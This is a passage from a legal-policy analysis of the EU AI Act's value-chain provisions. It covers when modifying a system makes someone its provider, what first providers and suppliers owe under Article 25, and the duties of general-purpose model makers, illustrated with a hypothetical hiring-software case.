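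Schnurr reaches a similar conclusion about a retailer that adapts software for screening job applicants. The retailer adds appraisal and attendance data, uses the software to choose employees for promotion, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. Together, these changes are likely to be substantial. The answer is less clear if the retailer makes only one smaller change, such as retraining the model every year on fresh applications of the same kind, or using it for every vacancy instead of only entry-level jobs. The retailer might also change the scoring weights using controls that the vendor supplied, which alters no code or training data but could still change who reaches the shortlist.

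Some of these cases are easier to decide by looking at the system's purpose. Annex III lists recruitment and promotion as separate uses, and Schnurr thinks a move from one listed use to another can be assumed to be substantial. Using recruitment software for more jobs stays within one listed use, and the Act sets no threshold for when such an expansion becomes substantial.

The third possibility is that the hospital uses a general chatbot to rank applicants. If its IT department writes a standard prompt, connects the chatbot to the application system and gives recruiters a ranked list, Article 25(1)(c) applies. The hospital has given a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose and becomes the provider, although it has not changed the chatbot at all. (Separate rules cover changes to the model underneath.)

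Schnurr regards it as unclear whether everyday uses of the chatbot are close enough to recruitment to make the employer a provider. For example, a recruiter might ask it to summarise a long CV or make a table comparing six candidates' diplomas, and then rank the candidates without its help. The same doubt arises at a university where teachers use a chatbot to write model answers and then mark the exams by hand.

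Part of the difficulty is that the Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, so it is not obvious how a customer can change that purpose simply by using the system differently. The Act also uses the term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" for use that departs from the intended purpose but results from predictable human behaviour. A manager who asks the chatbot to rank 40 nurses on one busy afternoon seems more to be misusing the product than giving it a new purpose. If the hospital made this its normal procedure, it would better be described as giving the chatbot a new purpose.

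A low threshold would turn thousands of employers into providers because of what individual staff type into a chatbot. Schnurr warns that this could undermine the Act's proportionate approach. But if a high threshold means the hospital is not a provider, and the chatbot's maker never intended it for recruitment, nobody owes the nurses the bias tests and documentation that the law requires for purpose-built hiring software. A sensible threshold would depend on whether the output influences who gets the job, and whether the hospital knows of the practice and allows it to continue.

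Interface changes such as new colours, larger type or a French translation of the menus should not affect compliance. But recruiters also use the interface to oversee the system. If the hospital's new screen hides applications below the pass mark, or replaces a score and its explanation with "not suitable", recruiters can no longer question the ranking properly. That affects compliance with Article 14, which covers human oversight, so the hospital could become the provider without changing the model.

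### Why the list of planned changes matters

The first provider's conformity assessment could settle many of these questions in advance. Suppose the Canadian firm's assessment allows hospitals to retrain the software on job applications once a year, provided they run a built-in test afterwards and the miss rate stays at or below 15% both for nurses under 50 and for those aged 50 and over.

If a hospital retrains the software and the new version misses 9% of qualified younger nurses and 13% of qualified older ones, the change is within the firm's plan and the hospital remains a deployer. If the new version misses 8% and 24%, the change exceeds the plan's limits, and a hospital that used it would probably become the provider. Retraining on staff records would fall outside the plan regardless of the test results, because the firm had planned only for retraining on job applications.

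A less careful firm might write only that "customers may retrain the software on their own data." This would not be enough for systems that keep learning, because the provider must determine in advance how both the system and its performance may change, and document it. For other systems, the Act requires only that the provider has "foreseen or planned" the change, so the firm could claim that its sentence was sufficient. That claim should fail, because an assessment cannot confirm that results are acceptable if nobody has examined them.

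Schnurr points out that providers can choose strategically how many changes to plan for. A firm that plans for many has more to test and remains responsible for the results, but its customers can make those changes without becoming providers. Planning for very few saves the firm money and shifts the risk to its customers. The instructions for use must describe the planned changes, so a hospital can compare suppliers on this point before it buys.

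A planned change to one system can still cause problems in another. In an example from the same paper, a hospital uses software to estimate each patient's risk before surgery. A second system uses the estimate to advise on anaesthesia, and a third uses it to decide when to alert ward staff. The maker of the first system recalibrates it on newer patients, as planned, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. But the same score now means something slightly different, and the other two systems may receive values they were never tested on. Staff may then be alerted too late, even though nobody has substantially modified any of the systems. The definition of substantial modification covers one system at a time and does not deal well with such effects.

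### What the first provider still owes

The proposal released the original provider from its duties without requiring it to help the new provider. A hospital that had retrained a firm's software would have needed the firm's documentation and test results, but Article 28 gave it no right to them.

The 2024 Act added a duty to cooperate closely with the new provider, including by supplying the necessary information and the "reasonably expected technical access". Since July 2026, Article 25(2) has specified that this includes three things, where relevant:

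- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance with the provider's obligations under Article 16
- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

For the hospital that retrained the software on staff records, the documentation would cover the original training data and why the firm chose its metrics. The known limitations would include the 30% miss rate for older nurses, if the firm had measured it. Technical access might mean a test account where the hospital could run the same 800 applications through the old and new versions.

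The duty covers only known failures, so a firm that never compared age groups has nothing to report. Article 25 sets no deadline and does not specify who pays. The firm is allowed to protect its trade secrets, so it and the hospital could argue at length over how much of the model the hospital may examine. The firm may also not know it has this duty because, as Schnurr notes, the Act does not appear to require the new provider to tell the old one about the modification.

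The European Parliament proposed the three-part list. Its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) contains the amendments Parliament adopted on 26 March and presents the list as an addition to the Commission's draft. The vote on the whole package was 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to Parliament's web summary of the same title. Because the vote covered every amendment together, it is weak evidence of support for this particular change.

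Parliament explained many of its other changes in new recitals but gave no reasons for this amendment, and the recitals on high-risk systems in the final regulation do not explain it either. The most likely reason is that the 2024 wording was vague. A new provider could ask for the "necessary information" without either side knowing what that included.

Parliament's version would have placed the same duty on providers of general-purpose models that other companies build into high-risk systems. The final text leaves these providers out of Article 25(2) and adds "AI model" to the separate rule on written agreements with suppliers. It also replaces Parliament's "reasonable" technical access with "targeted" technical access, which suggests narrower access.

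### Ruling out high-risk use

A first provider has no duty to cooperate if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. This exemption matters most for general-purpose systems. The Canadian firm could not use it for its hiring software, which was high-risk from the start, but the maker of the chatbot could.

The exemption is badly drafted because it provides that "this paragraph" does not apply, and the paragraph also contains the sentence releasing the first provider. Read literally, the paragraph would release a company that had allowed high-risk use but not one that had forbidden it. The legislators can hardly have meant this. The end of the exemption mentions only the duties to cooperate and hand over documentation, which also suggests that they did not.

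The 2026 reform made the duty to help more precise, but it also changed that ending in a way that makes the duty easier to avoid. The 2024 text mentioned only the obligation to hand over documentation, so a hospital could have argued that the chatbot's maker still had to warn it about known failures. The amended text also mentions cooperation, which makes that argument much harder to make. Parliament's amendment had kept the old wording, so the broader exemption must have entered the text during the later negotiations.

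One objection is that this lets companies disclaim responsibility with a single sentence. The chatbot's maker loses almost nothing by forbidding recruitment in its terms of service, and it can keep collecting subscription fees from hospitals that ignore the ban. The hospital becomes the provider of a system it cannot examine, and if it goes ahead anyway, the nurses bear the consequences.

But it seems unfair to make a company prepare for a use it has forbidden. A chatbot may have millions of users, and its maker cannot write a compliance file for every high-risk purpose those users might think of. Such a duty would also extend the burdens of the high-risk tier to companies that deliberately stayed out of it. The hospital can instead buy from a supplier that permits and supports use in recruitment. If it cannot get the documentation it needs to comply, it cannot lawfully use the chatbot to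 rank nurses.

The exemption is harder to abuse because the definition of intended purpose also covers advertising. If a company promotes its chatbot to recruiters, an authority could treat the company as the provider of a high-risk system from the beginning, and the exemption would not help it.

The case for the exemption is strong for documentation and technical access, which take time and money to provide, but much weaker for known failures. If the chatbot's maker has found that its product ranks older applicants lower, telling the hospital would take little time or money and could protect many people. The legislators could have exempted companies from the expensive duties and kept the duty to warn about known failures.

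Much will depend on how "clearly" is interpreted. The Act does not specify where the exclusion must appear or whether the maker must do anything to enforce it. A notice that users see when they upload a batch of CVs is clearer than a line on page 30 of the terms. Schnurr asks for guidance on this and on whether companies should back up the exclusion with technical safeguards, such as making the chatbot refuse to rank job applicants. It is harder to require companies to monitor their customers, because those that sell access through an online interface may see little of how customers use the results.

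It is also unclear whether the exclusion works when the customer builds the chatbot into a larger hiring system, because the maker is then also a supplier under Article 25(4), which has no equivalent exemption.

### CERRE's proposals and the missing guidelines

When CERRE published Schnurr's paper in June 2026, the AI Office had released draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. It had not yet released its guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the value chain. Companies need these well before 2 December 2027, when Article 25 begins to apply to hiring software.

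The paper makes six recommendations for these guidelines. The most practical is to publish criteria and lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial, with examples that both engineers and lawyers can use. EU guidance on medical software already has such examples and a flowchart. Draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, which defines substantial modification in a similar way, includes examples of software updates that count as substantial and updates that do not.

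Schnurr also wants a clearer threshold for changes of purpose, and rules for general-purpose systems and agents. The Act's test compares a modified system with the one the provider assessed, but a chatbot that was never high-risk has no such assessment. The problem is worse with agents, because an agent may start ranking applicants as a step in a larger task without anyone having decided to use it for recruitment.

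Schnurr also recommends that the AI Office explain where the boundary lies between exempt research and real-world testing. The Act exempts research and testing before a product goes on sale, but not testing in real-world conditions. Suppose the Canadian firm tries out a new version on half of the hospital's applications and compares the results with the old version's. The firm may call this research, but it affects actual hiring decisions about the nurses in that half. The remaining recommendations are to spell out who must inform and help whom after a modification, and to align the Act's terms and enforcement with other product laws and across EU countries.

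The paper argues that routine updates should generally not count as substantial modifications, since companies might otherwise delay improving their systems to avoid a new assessment. That risk is real, but small changes can add up. Five updates that each raise the miss rate for older nurses by two percentage points would take it from 10% to 20%, even if no single update looked important. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider periodic checks on whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification, but acknowledges that these would add to the burden on companies.

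As with CERRE's papers on the value chain, corporate members gave support or input. Companies that frequently update their software would benefit from a generous rule on routine changes, but they would have less reason to welcome the periodic checks. The AI Office should not adopt the rule without the checks.

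## What suppliers owe to the provider of a high-risk system

The duty to help a new provider applies after someone has changed a finished system. The Canadian firm also needs help earlier from its suppliers, including the maker of the language model, the job site that sold it old job applications, and a cloud host that runs the software. If they refuse to answer its questions, the firm may be unable to complete its documentation or explain its results, but it still has all the provider's duties.

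### From a recital to a written agreement

The duty of these suppliers to help has gone through four versions:

| | Proposal, 2021 | Parliament's position, 2023 | The Act, 2024 | The amended Act, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where it appears | Recital 60 | Articles 28 and 28a | Article 25(4) | Article 25(4) |
| Legal force | None: suppliers "should cooperate" | Binding: a written agreement | Binding: a written agreement | Binding: a written agreement |
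| What suppliers provide | Software, tools, components, pre-trained models, data, network services | Tools, services, components, processes | The same as in 2023, plus AI systems | The same as in 2024, plus AI models |
| Whom they must help | Providers, users and authorities | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers of high-risk systems |
| Standard contract terms | None | The Commission must write them | The AI Office may write them | The AI Office may write them |
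| Unfair terms imposed on small firms | No rule | Not binding on the small firm | No rule | No rule |

Parliament's version made the duty binding but also narrowed it. Recital 60 called for suppliers to help users and authorities as well as providers. Under Article 25(4), the French hospital cannot demand help from the maker of the language model and has to ask the Canadian firm, which may not know the answer.

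The recital names both pre-trained models and data, but the lists of 2023 and 2024 no longer included them. The legislators restored only models in July 2026, so the job site's position is still uncertain.

### The dropped ban on unfair terms

A written agreement may not help much if one side dictates it. Suppose the model maker sends the Canadian firm a standard contract that limits the model maker's help to what is on its website. The contract also makes the model maker the sole judge of whether this help is sufficient, and requires the firm to pay any resulting fine. The firm, which has 200 employees, asks for changes and gets none.

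Under Article 28a of Parliament's text, unfair contract terms that another company had imposed on a small or medium-sized company or a start-up would not have bound it. A term counted as imposed if the protected company had tried and failed to negotiate it. A term was unfair if, for example, it shifted the law's fines onto the other party or gave one side the exclusive right to decide whether the information met the contract. The company that supplied the term would have had to prove that it had not imposed it.

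The ban was dropped in the negotiations with the Council, and the Act's recitals do not explain why. Companies and civil society groups still raise the underlying problem. Hacker and colleagues list unclear responsibilities and the transfer of liability among the value-chain difficulties they found in their research. The Data Act, a separate EU law that has applied since September 2025, contains a similar ban, but only for terms about data access and use. That ban might help the Canadian firm against the job site, but probably not against the model maker.

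Some protection remains if Schnurr is right that the duty in Article 25(4) is mandatory. On this reading, the parties can decide how the supplier will help but cannot agree that it will not help at all. A contract that offers just a web page would then be acceptable only if the page contained what the firm needed.

### What the agreement has to cover

Article 25(4) applies to anything "used or integrated" in a high-risk system. This clearly includes the language model and the cloud service. It probably also includes a program the firm uses only to test its software for bias, because the accompanying recital, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 88*, mentions model testing and evaluation.

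The agreement must specify the necessary information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance. For the language model, the information could be test results for different age groups, and technical access could be an account for running tests. Other assistance might be an engineer's help investigating a fault. The Act does not explain "capabilities", but the word could cover functions such as the option to stay on a fixed version of the model.

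The help must enable the provider to "fully comply" with the Act, but it must also be based on the "generally acknowledged state of the art". In EU product law, this phrase usually means what specialists broadly accept as good practice, which may fall well short of the latest research. The firm can reasonably ask the model maker to compare results for men and women if model makers commonly do this, but it cannot demand that the model maker trace one nurse's low score to particular training documents if there is no accepted way to do so.

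The Act requires both sides to make the agreement, but it does not oblige the model maker to sell to the firm. If a supplier finds the duty too uncertain or costly, it may refuse customers in high-risk fields. Schnurr warns that this could be especially harmful in areas such as medicine, where AI may do the most good.

A supplier that sells its product but refuses to help faces little risk of being penalised by the authorities. Article 99 of the 2024 text requires countries to set penalties for operators, and a supplier of tools or services is not an operator. The article also sets no maximum fine for breaching Article 25(4). Most of the pressure therefore falls on the Canadian firm, which cannot lawfully sell its software unless it can show that the software complies.

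### Open-source suppliers

Article 25(4) exempts anyone who makes tools, services, processes or components available to the public under a free and open-source licence. A volunteer who publishes a program for reading PDF files under such a licence therefore does not have to sign an agreement with the Canadian firm. Without this exemption, the developer of a popular program could face thousands of requests. The firm can also inspect the program's code. Recital 89 only encourages such developers to publish documents such as model cards, which are short descriptions of a model's uses, limits and test results.

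This exemption does not cover general-purpose models, even free ones. A firm that downloads one can run and alter it, but can learn little from the files about the training data or the failures its maker knows about. The rule makes sense in principle but is hard to apply, because the maker may not know who has downloaded its model. A page of standard terms might count as the written agreement if it contained the information that companies building high-risk systems need.

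The July 2026 amendment added "AI model" to the list of what suppliers provide, but not to the open-source exemption. This omission is only a weak argument that a small open-source model made only for reading CVs has lost its exemption. The exemption expressly excludes general-purpose models, which would be unnecessary if it did not cover models in the first place.

### Trade secrets

Article 25(5) protects intellectual property and trade secrets, but only in relation to paragraphs 2 and 3, while the suppliers' duty is in paragraph 4. This looks like a drafting mistake, since paragraph 3 is about product manufacturers and requires no disclosure. Recital 88 states that suppliers should help without compromising their trade secrets, so a court would probably protect those secrets anyway.

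The model maker could therefore refuse to hand over its source code or the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. It is less clear whether it could withhold test results. Suppliers may consider them commercially sensitive, but the Canadian firm may need them to show that its own software is accurate enough under Article 15.

Schnurr suggests that the way a supplier shares information should depend on how sensitive it is. The supplier could publish a general description of its product and share test results with the provider in confidence. It could show its most sensitive records, such as those on internal procedures or security weaknesses, to an authority or a trusted auditor instead of the provider.

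An auditor could work well for the language model. The auditor could examine the model maker's bias tests and confirm to the firm that they were sound, without revealing how they worked. The parties could arrange this by contract. Sending the information only to an authority would be a bigger step, because Article 25(4) requires suppliers to help the provider. The firm would also have to sign a declaration of conformity that depended on evidence it had never seen.

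### What the hiring firm would need

The same paper suggests what suppliers might share to help the provider meet six of its duties. The table applies these suggestions to the hiring software, with some added examples.

| Provider's duty | From the model maker | From the job site | From the cloud host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | The model's intended purpose, the risks found, the measures taken and the tests run | Known problems, such as employers who did not record whom they hired | Known risks of the service, such as losing applications during an outage |
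| Data governance (Article 10) | The general content of the training data, known gaps and results of bias tests | Where and when the applications were made, the mix of ages, missing fields and how the site cleaned the data | Usually nothing, unless it also prepares data |
| Record-keeping (Article 12) | Whether it logs requests, and which version of the model answered each one | Usually nothing | Access to the logs on its computers |
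| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Performance in French and on long or scanned CVs, and known weaknesses | The error rate in its records | Security measures and updates |
| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | Notice of changes to the model and newly discovered faults | Notice if the records turn out to be wrong | Notice before it replaces or withdraws a version of the model it hosts |
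| Serious incidents (Article 73) | Similar incidents in other customers' systems, and any correction | Help in checking whether its data caused the harm | Quick access to the relevant logs |

Schnurr presents the suggestions as a basis for discussion. The firm may also need help with technical documentation, instructions for deployers, human oversight and corrective action, which the suggestions do not cover.

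The firm does not need to ask for everything in the table. It can measure the miss rate for older nurses by running its own software on old applications, but this would not reveal that the model maker has already had complaints about Romanian diplomas. The paper proposes that a supplier should, at minimum, hand over whatever the provider needs for compliance and cannot reasonably find out for itself.

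Logs need particular attention in the contract because Article 19 requires the provider to keep logs only if they are under its control. If the language model runs on its maker's computers, the firm may have a record of the nurse's final score but not of how the model processed the nurse's CV. Unless the contract covers these records, the model maker may delete them the same day.

After a serious incident, Article 73 requires the provider to investigate and to cooperate with the authorities, but it does not require suppliers to help with the investigation. Any duty to help has to come from the written agreement.

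The agreement should also specify which information the supplier must volunteer and which it need only provide on request. The firm knows when it needs to investigate a particular rejection, so it makes sense for the firm to ask. But it cannot ask about a change it has not heard of, so the supplier should announce changes unprompted. If the CV-reading service had been required to notify its customers of changes, the Canadian firm would have known about the switch to a cheaper model before older diplomas began to disappear.

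### Direct agreements or a chain

All this depends on the firm knowing its suppliers. There may be companies beyond its accountability horizon that it has never dealt with and cannot name.

The planned version of the hiring software uses an agent to search the web. Suppose the firm rents this agent from a platform company that combines four language models from different makers and connects them to five outside services, including a search engine and a register of diplomas. The firm has a contract only with the platform company.

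The firm could solve this by making a direct agreement with each of the ten suppliers. Article 25(4) supports this, because it mentions only agreements between the supplier and the provider of the high-risk system. But the platform may not reveal which models it uses, and their makers may never have heard of the firm. If 20 hiring firms rented the same agent, they would need 200 agreements in total.

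The alternative is to pass information from link to link. Each of the 20 firms would make one agreement with the platform, and the platform would make nine with its own suppliers, for a total of 29. If the platform replaced one of the models, only one of the 29 agreements would have to change.

Schnurr prefers the chain because it builds on companies' existing contracts and on what each company knows about its own suppliers. He finds some support in Recital 88, which refers to inputs "incorporated by the provider into the AI system". This could mean that the duty covers only what the provider itself builds in. But this support is weak, because the article also covers inputs that are merely "used" in the system, and a recital cannot override an article.

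Article 25(4) requires the platform to help the hiring firm but does not clearly require the model makers to help the platform. They might do so under their contracts or the separate rules for general-purpose models, but a small company that supplies one of the other services may owe the platform nothing. Schnurr acknowledges this legal gap and asks for guidance on it.

Information can also arrive late or not at all. Suppose the firm learns of a serious incident and asks the platform for help the same day. The platform takes four days to pass the request to a model maker, the model maker takes six days to answer, and the platform takes another four to forward the reply. The firm gets the answer on day 14, one day before its usual deadline for reporting the incident. In another case, a model maker might warn the platform that the new version of its model reads long documents less reliably.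 The platform might see no reason to tell a hiring firm, even though the change could affect how the firm's system reads the long CVs of experienced nurses.

Neither design works well for the search engine, which the agent contacts only while the software is running. The platform may have only the search company's standard terms, and it has no contract with the newspaper whose old article the agent finds. The AI Act Service Desk calls the Commission's thinking on agents preliminary, in a reply that predates the 2026 amendment.

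The chain is the more workable starting point, but urgent warnings should not have to pass through every link. Model makers could publish the known faults of each version, so that the hiring firm could read them without a contract. For the search engine, the firm would still have to rely on its own tests and limits.

### How far the duty should reach

The paper proposes two main limits on this duty. It should apply only to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system, and the provider should be able to request only what it needs to meet a specific obligation under the Act. The more an input affects the system's risks, the more the provider could ask for, so the maker of the model that scores the nurses would have to explain much more than the company that sends out the rejection emails.

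Without these limits, a model maker with 5,000 business customers that each sent 100 questions would have to answer half a million, and urgent questions about a dangerous fault could get lost among them. Suppliers that had never aimed at high-risk uses might also have to prepare for them.

Tying requests to a specific obligation fits the text well, because Article 25(4) covers only the help necessary for compliance. A direct contract requirement is much harder to find in the text, and it could seriously weaken protection. Many companies get their language model through a cloud host and have no contract with its maker. Even if the Canadian firm buys access from the model maker, the contract may be a general subscription that does not mention hiring software. The supplier with the most influence on the ranking could then owe the firm nothing under Article 25(4). That would be a strange result,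 since the legislators had just added AI models to the article by name.

Schnurr would also let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms. Article 25(4) gives suppliers no such exemption, though Article 25(2) gives one to first providers. The legislators amended both paragraphs in 2026 without adding one for suppliers, which suggests they did not want it, although they may not have considered it.

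As a safeguard, the proposed exclusion would not protect a supplier that had a contract concerning the high-risk system and had knowingly accepted that use. The Commission's draft guidelines on classification treat providers similarly. According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or general marketing promote them. But if protection depends on what a supplier knew, suppliers have a reason not to ask what their customers are doing.

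A better test might be whether the provider has told the supplier in writing that the product is used in a high-risk system. The search company would owe nothing until a provider notified it, and the model maker could not avoid the duty by keeping its contracts vague. A supplier could still refuse to serve the provider, but it would have to do so openly, and the provider could look for another supplier before the software reached any hospital.

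CERRE's corporate members include Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. Microsoft, which supplies models and cloud services to many other companies, could benefit from narrow limits. The paper also predates the final amendment, as it came out in June 2026, after negotiators reached a political agreement but before legislators adopted the text. Its summary of Article 25(4) treats models as a kind of component.

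### The guidelines and model terms

The European Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists eleven sets of guidance that the Commission planned to develop in 2026. One covers responsibilities along the AI value chain, and others cover the high-risk requirements and the reporting of serious incidents. The list does not mention the voluntary model terms for contracts with suppliers.

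By early December 2026, the Commission appeared to have published neither the value-chain guidelines nor the model terms. The Act sets no deadline for the model terms and does not require the AI Office to write them. Besides the draft on classification, the Commission had produced a draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment, and it asked for comments on the template in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*.

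Other model contracts are only partial substitutes. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* are for public bodies that buy AI, and include a full version for high-risk systems. The clauses are non-binding and were updated in March 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses*. If the French hospital is public, it could use them in its contract with the Canadian firm, but they were not written for the firm's contracts with its own suppliers. SCL AI Group's *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* (2024), a private set, includes a clause on suppliers to providers but predates the 2026 amendment.

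The firm will need its agreements in place by 2 December 2027, and negotiations with a large model maker could take months. For the language model, Schnurr suggests starting with the documentation that makers of general-purpose models must already give to companies that build on those models. That documentation covers models for every kind of use, so the firm would still have to ask how well the model handles job applications from nurses.

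## General-purpose models as a separate link in the chain

The model maker must provide that documentation even if nobody builds a high-risk system on its model. This duty was not in the 2021 proposal, which, as Engler and Renda noted, did not mention general-purpose models. Parliament and the Council tried several ways of covering these models before settling on a separate chapter.

### Why the proposal had no place for them

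The 2021 proposal classified systems by intended purpose, so a language model sold for no particular purpose was not high-risk. Its maker had no binding duties, and all the duties for high-risk systems fell on a Canadian firm that built hiring software on the model.

As a result, a company that built a small ranking model for three hospitals had all the provider's duties, while a company whose language model was used in a thousand hiring tools had none, even though a fault in that model could affect far more applicants.

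### The attempts at an answer

The Council's first draft confirmed the gap. In November 2021 the Slovenian government, which was chairing the Council's negotiations, proposed an Article 52a under which selling a general-purpose system would not by itself bring the system under the law. Whoever gave the system a regulated purpose would be the provider. This clarified the Canadian firm's legal position but did not help the firm.

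France took over the chair in January 2022 and reversed the approach. Articles 4a to 4c of the version that governments agreed in December 2022 extended the high-risk requirements to any general-purpose system that customers might use for a high-risk purpose. The Commission would first have adapted the requirements to these systems. The model maker would then have assessed its own product, kept technical documentation and given the necessary information to companies like the Canadian firm.

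The maker could avoid these duties by excluding every high-risk use in its instructions. But it had to do so in good faith, and the exclusion did not count if the maker had good reason to expect misuse. If it learned of misuse, it had to act. The Act also exempts companies that forbid customers to turn their systems into high-risk ones, but with none of these safeguards.

Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, after ChatGPT had made general-purpose models famous. Its Article 28b covered "foundation models", which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The maker would have had to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. It would also have had to check its data for bias, involve independent experts in testing, set up a quality management system, register the model and write instructions to help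 downstream providers comply. These duties would have applied even if the maker issued a disclaimer or used an open-source licence.

Negotiators pulled back from this approach in the final talks. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued in a joint paper that the law should regulate uses of AI and leave the makers of foundation models to follow codes of conduct. The compromise became Chapter V of the Act, which has a short list of duties for all general-purpose models and a longer one for the most capable.

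The table shows what each text would have required of a model maker whose model ended up in the hiring software.

| Text | Duties of the model maker | Could it opt out? |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal, April 2021 | Nothing binding | No need |
| Council draft, November 2021 | Nothing binding | No need |
| Council position, December 2022 | Adapted high-risk requirements, self-assessment, information for the Canadian firm | Yes, by excluding all high-risk uses in good faith |
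| Parliament's position, June 2023 | Risk reduction, bias checks, expert testing, quality management, registration, instructions for the firm | No |
| The Act, 2024 | Documentation for authorities and for the firm, a copyright policy, a public summary of training data; risk reduction only for the most capable models | No, but most open-source makers need not write the documentation |

The Council's 2022 version might have helped the nurses most, because it would have held the model maker to the same kind of requirements as the hiring firm, but most makers would probably have avoided those requirements by excluding high-risk uses. Parliament's version removed that option but would have required companies to foresee threats to democracy from products with millions of unknown uses. The Act requires less of most makers, but they cannot avoid its requirements with a disclaimer.

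### What the model maker owes now

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. That is hard to measure, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rule of thumb. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single calculations, such as a multiplication) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

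A model that can only transcribe speech does not qualify as a general-purpose model, however much computation was used to train it. By the same reasoning, a model that can only turn scanned CVs into text would not qualify, and its maker would owe the Canadian firm only what their written agreement required.

Article 53 gives makers of general-purpose models four main duties: to keep technical documentation for the authorities, supply separate documentation to downstream providers, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of their training data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on these rules, makers have to give the authorities documentation only on request but should give it to downstream providers without being asked.

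The minimum contents of the two sets differ:

| Content | For the authorities (Article 53(1)(a) and Annex XI) | For the Canadian firm (Annex XII) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks and acceptable uses | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture and size of the model | Yes | Yes |
| How to build it into a system | Yes | Yes |
| Type and origin of the training data | Yes | Yes |
| How the maker looked for bias in the data | Yes | No |
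| Main design choices and training process | Yes | No |
| Test results | Yes | No |
| Computing power and energy used | Yes | No |

The firm most needs the bias checks and test results, and Annex XII requires neither. The firm's best argument for getting them is that the annex sets only a minimum. Article 53 also requires the documentation to give downstream providers a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, and to enable them to comply with their own duties. If the maker knows its model misreads older French diplomas, that is surely a limitation. However, the maker may protect its trade secrets.

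The voluntary Code of Practice for these models, published in July 2025, helps a little because its signatories promise to answer a downstream provider's requests for further necessary information within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances.

The Canadian firm faces another difficulty if it buys its model outside the EU, say from an American company. According to the guidelines, the model enters the EU market when the hiring software does, and the American company is the model's provider unless it has clearly excluded distribution and use in the EU. If it has, the Canadian firm becomes the provider of the model as well as the software. It would then have to document how another company designed and trained the model, which is probably impossible. The firm should therefore check the licence for such an exclusion before it starts building the software.

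### Open-source models and systemic risk

A maker that releases its model under a free and open-source licence does not have to write either set of documentation, but it still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The Commission does not count a model as open-source if its licence forbids commercial use or if people can reach it only through its maker's paid platform.

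To qualify for the open-source exemption, the maker must publish the model's weights and architecture and information on how to use it, including its capabilities and limitations. The Canadian firm would then have some of what it needs and could run its own tests. The guidelines also allow an open-source licence to restrict uses that pose a significant risk to fundamental rights, so a maker might be able to forbid the model's use in hiring and keep the exemption.

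The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the rule-of-thumb threshold for classifying a model as general-purpose. The Commission can also designate other models with equivalent capabilities or impact. Under Article 55, the maker of such a model must test it, including through adversarial testing. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

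These extra duties may do little for the nurses. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes negative effects on fundamental rights that can spread through the value chain, so bias in a model used by a thousand hiring tools might qualify. But discrimination is not one of the four risks that signatories to the Code of Practice must always assess, which are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

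### When modifying a model makes someone its provider

According to a recital of the Act, companies can turn an existing model into a new one by modifying it, but the Act does not specify when the modifier becomes the provider. Under the guidelines, this happens only when the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computation used for the original training. A separate test determines whether a high-risk system has been substantially modified.

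For many language models, the guidelines estimate training computation as 6 × P × D. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the pieces of text it learned from. One of the models in the guidelines' annex has 1.7 billion parameters and learned from 36 trillion tokens:

6 × 1.7 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 3.7 × 10²³ operations.

A third of that is about 1.2 × 10²³.

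Suppose the Canadian firm fine-tunes this model on 200,000 old job applications of about 1,000 tokens each, and goes through them three times. That makes 600 million tokens:

6 × 1.7 billion × 600 million ≈ 6.1 × 10¹⁸ operations.

The firm has used one 60,000th of the original computation, so it would need 20,000 times as much to reach the threshold. That would take four billion job applications of the same length, with the same three passes.

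The number of parameters appears in both calculations and cancels out, so in ordinary fine-tuning, the firm becomes the provider if it trains the model on more than a third as much text as the maker did.

If the firm can neither find out nor estimate the original figure, it uses a third of 10²³ instead, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. In this example, that gives about 3.3 × 10²², roughly a quarter of the true threshold. Customers of a maker that keeps its training figures secret may therefore face a lower threshold, though the Canadian firm would still be far below it.

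The Commission had first considered a much lower threshold. *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird, explains that the April 2025 consultation used a fixed threshold for all models, a third of the computation then proposed for defining a general-purpose model. That is about 3.3 × 10²¹ operations.

The Commission justifies the relative threshold on the grounds that training on the same text takes more computation in a larger model. A fixed threshold would catch small changes to large models and miss bigger changes to small ones. This is a sound reason for a relative threshold, but it does not explain the choice of one third. A modification to a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ to reach the threshold, which is more than the Act requires to presume that an entirely new model poses systemic risk.

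The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the test and calls it "primarily forward-looking". A company whose modification did meet it would usually have to document only its own changes and the new data. This fairly light burden weakens the case for setting the bar so high. A company that modified a systemic-risk model enough to meet the test would have a much heavier burden, because it would also take on the duties in Article 55.

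### Cheap changes with large effects

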